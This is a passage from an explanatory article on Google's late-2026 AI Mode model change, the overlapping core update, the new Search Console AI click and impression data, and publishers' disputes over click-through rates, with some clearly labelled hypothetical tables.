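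Schwartz (2026) noted in *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* on 2 December that Google had already announced another core update for that month, so waiting for more data will help only until that update starts. Owners should save their figures for the days between 24 November and the start of the update, even though those days include the biggest shopping weekend of the year.

### What Search Console shows

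In June 2026 Google added a report on generative AI to Search Console, its free tool for website owners. The report covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, and by the end of August Google was rolling it out worldwide. Until December it counted only impressions, so owners could see that Google had linked to their sites but not whether anyone had clicked.

Google added clicks and click-through rates on 1 December. Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that the figures cover only links shown in Search's generative AI features and visits from those links. Sanchez (2026) says in *Search Console AI Clicks* that the report came with about three months of click history. That history begins about ten weeks before the switch to Hydrogen, which helps anyone studying the switch.

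The AI clicks are also part of a site's ordinary Search total, so owners who add the two figures will count those visits twice. They should subtract instead:

| Clicks per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Search total | 1,000 | 950 |
| From AI Overviews and AI Mode | 200 | 300 |
| Everything else | 800 | 650 |

This hypothetical site's total clicks fell by only 5%, but its clicks from ordinary results fell by 19%.

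Hydrogen's effect is hard to judge from the report, which covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together even though Google uses Hydrogen much less in AI Overviews. A gain in AI Mode and a loss in AI Overviews could cancel out.

Owners also can't see the individual questions. Google groups them into topics because many are unique and, it says, publishing them would breach its privacy standards. A boot reviewer may learn that their site appeared for a topic such as waterproof footwear, but not that it dropped out of answers to a particular question about wide feet.

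Google is also adding an impression share figure, which Sanchez says comes in bands of 20 percentage points. If one band runs from 20% to 40%, a site that rose from 21% to 39% would see no change, while one that rose from 39% to 41% would move up a band.

The largest gap in the reports is people who never visit a site. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, points out that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. If someone reads an AI answer about boots and closes the page without clicking, Search Console doesn't record which site they would have visited without the answer.

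### Earlier model changes that overlapped with core updates

As in November, Google's December 2025 core update overlapped with a change to AI Mode's default model. The update ran from 11 to 29 December, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Flash For Google AI Mode* (2025) reported on 18 December that Gemini 3 Flash was becoming the default worldwide. On the day the update began, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025) reported that Google was putting more links within AI Mode's answers and adding short explanations of why a link might be worth opening. The core update, the new model and the link changes were therefore all possible causes if a website's visits from AI Mode rose or fell that month.

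Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in AI Mode on 19 May 2026 and began a core update on 21 May, two weeks after announcing another set of changes to links. All three changes of AI Mode's default model in a year came during a core update or within two days of one.

This timing is weak evidence that Google coordinates model launches with core updates. The May model launch was at Google's annual developer conference, whose date has nothing to do with ranking, and companies often release a lot of work before the December holidays. But site owners can't treat the November overlap as a one-off and wait for a core update that doesn't coincide with a model launch.

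The switch to Gemini 3 in AI Overviews is the easiest model change to separate from a core update. Google made Gemini 3 the default model there in late January 2026, four weeks after the last core update ended, and the next did not begin until 27 March. Anyone who saved AI Overviews from that January could compare the sites they linked to before and after the switch with little interference from a core update. Site owners couldn't make the same comparison with clicks, because Search Console did not yet report AI features separately.

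### Whether the links cover a broader range of sites

Stein promised "a broader range of helpful links than before". Schwartz reports that Google's Rajan Patel promised "even more links" the same day. Neither executive gave a number in the statements Schwartz quotes.

A researcher could test both promises by putting the same 100 questions to AI Mode before and after the switch. The results might look like this:

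| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Links per answer | 6 | 9 |
| Different sites per answer | 4 | 5 |
| Different sites across all 100 answers | 240 | 180 |
| Clicks from all 100 answers | 12 | 11 |

With these invented results, Patel's promise would be true, and so would Stein's for a person reading one answer. But a quarter fewer sites would get any links, because the extra links would go to large sites that already appear in many answers. Total visits to websites would also fall slightly. Owners of small sites depend on the range of sites across all answers, whereas a reader benefits most from the range within the answer they are reading.

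The October changes make "than before" harder to interpret. Four weeks before Hydrogen, Google said it had made "continued and substantial increases" in the links within its AI answers and was placing them higher more often. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* that Google did not say how common such links were or how much it had increased them. Someone who compares answers from September and December may therefore find many more links and attribute to Hydrogen an increase that came from a design decision in October.

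One of two ways to isolate the model's effect is the side-by-side test of Hydrogen and Gemini 3.8 Flash outside AI Mode, run on the same day with Google Search switched on for both. The rankings are then the same, so any difference in the linked sites comes mostly from the models.

The other method keeps the model constant and lets the rankings change. AI Ultra subscribers could already choose Gemini 4 Carbon in AI Mode before the core update, and Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* on 16 November that Google had extended it to AI Pro. A subscriber who saved Carbon's answers from the first days of November could ask the same questions again after 24 November. If the linked sites changed about as much as they did in the default model's answers, the core update would be a better explanation than Hydrogen.

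Google has published one figure about finding new sites. Sanchez reports that on 1 December Google said nearly a third of clicks from its AI features go to a site the person had not visited from Search in the past year. This is encouraging for little-known sites, but Google did not give the same figure for ordinary results. That share may be just as high, since people often search for new things. Google also did not compare the weeks before and after Hydrogen, which it would have to do to support Stein's promise.

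### Whether people click

The Pew Research Center found that people were less likely to click on links when an AI Overview appeared, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in July 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, says that earlier studies found dramatic falls in click-through rates. A decline is plausible, since someone who has just read the answer has less reason to open a page.

The size of the effect is harder to establish by comparing searches with and without AI Overviews, because Google tends to show the summaries for certain kinds of question, and people may click less on those anyway. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound, for example, needs only one number. An experiment avoids this problem by hiding AI Overviews from a random half of a group of people and comparing how often each half clicks. Google could run one on a very large scale, since it already compares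 versions of Search before launching changes.

Google says its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week, and that half of the sites with daily impressions in those features get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. Schwartz, who reported both claims, said that statements like these made him chuckle.

The first claim doesn't include how many AI answers Google shows, so the billions of clicks could come from a large or a small share of them. The second implies that the other half of those sites get no such benefit, and it counts a tiny blog and a national newspaper equally.

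Other people's checks disagree with one another. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, combined data from ten sites and found that the click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half of that from web search. This can be true at the same time as Google's claim about half of sites, as an example with two sites shows:

| | AI impressions | AI clicks | Search impressions | Search clicks |
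|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small site | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 10,000 | 200 (2%) |
| Large site | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000,000 | 40,000 (4%) |
| Combined | 101,000 | 1,030 (1%) | 1,010,000 | 40,200 (4%) |

Half of these sites do better in AI features than in Search, but the combined rate for all the sites is only a quarter as high in AI features as in Search, because the large site accounts for nearly all the impressions.

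Contrary to Southern, Sanchez found that five small businesses had a higher click-through rate from AI features than from Search overall between 5 September and 4 December. The AI rate ranged from about 1.6 times the overall rate at a bin-cleaning company to almost five times at a portable storage company. A vehicle title service got 1,710 clicks from AI features, about half of all its clicks from Google. Its click-through rate was 2.8% from AI features and 1.45% from Search overall.

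Sanchez's agency sells SEO and offers readers a free check of their AI clicks on the same page, so it benefits if small businesses see AI answers as a source of customers. It chose the five sites from its clients because they had enough AI traffic to compare. A high ratio may reflect a site's weak ordinary rankings more than its success in AI answers. The storage company's overall rate was only 0.25%, which suggests that many of its impressions were in low positions where few people look. The three months include about ten weeks before Hydrogen and three after it, so the averages can't isolate the new model's effect.

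Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, compared two periods and found that AI impressions rose on every site checked, while click-through rates fell on most. Wilson-Beales acknowledges that the sites were not a representative sample of the web.

The click-through rate can fall while the number of visits stays roughly steady. In the invented test of 100 questions above, people saw 600 links before the switch and 900 after it. If each link counts as an impression, the rate fell from 2% to 1.2%, a drop of almost 40%, although clicks fell only from 12 to 11. Site owners should therefore check the number of clicks first and use the rate mainly to find pages that people see but rarely open.

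### Publishers' objections and Google's replies

Publishers supply much of the material AI Mode uses, and many earn money only when people visit their sites. When Stein presented an earlier set of links for AI Mode, the travel publisher Nate Hake asked why sites could not opt out of AI Mode without leaving Search, and why Google would not publish click figures, according to PPC Land's *Google enhances AI Mode with embedded links to boost web exploration*.

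Google has since acted on both points. On 31 August, it began the worldwide rollout of its switch for keeping a site out of AI answers (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*). It took longer to release the click figures. In October, Schwartz complained in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again* (2026) that Google kept redesigning its links to encourage clicks while withholding the data that would show whether the designs worked. Google replied that it was still working with site owners to learn which insights would help them most, and it released the data less than seven weeks later.

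The October redesign was Google's other answer to publishers. Besides adding links and moving them up, Google began to:

- test a section at the top of some answers with one or two links to official websites
- show carousels of recent articles in more countries and languages
- add pictures to the related links at the end of some answers
- test links on the names of publishers and creators in AI Mode's video results

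The official links could help someone who wants an airline's refund page rather than a summary. The links on publishers' names are less helpful because they lead first to a profile page on Google. Google gave no click figures for any of these changes. In May, it said only that people were "significantly more likely" to click on links labelled as belonging to their news subscriptions, according to Search Engine Journal.

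Google also pays some publishers for things like the right to display more of their content. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* mentions commercial partnerships with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers in over 50 countries, and a pilot programme with news publishers such as *Der Spiegel* and *El País*. These deals don't help a boot reviewer who has no contract and depends on visits.

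The ability to opt out is of limited use to such a site. If 200 of its 1,000 weekly clicks come from AI answers, it loses those 200 by opting out and needs 25% more clicks from ordinary results to make up for them. It has little reason to expect that increase, because Google can still show an AI answer based on other sites' reviews. Opting out would put more pressure on Google if many boot reviewers did it together, but each would gain by staying in while the others left.
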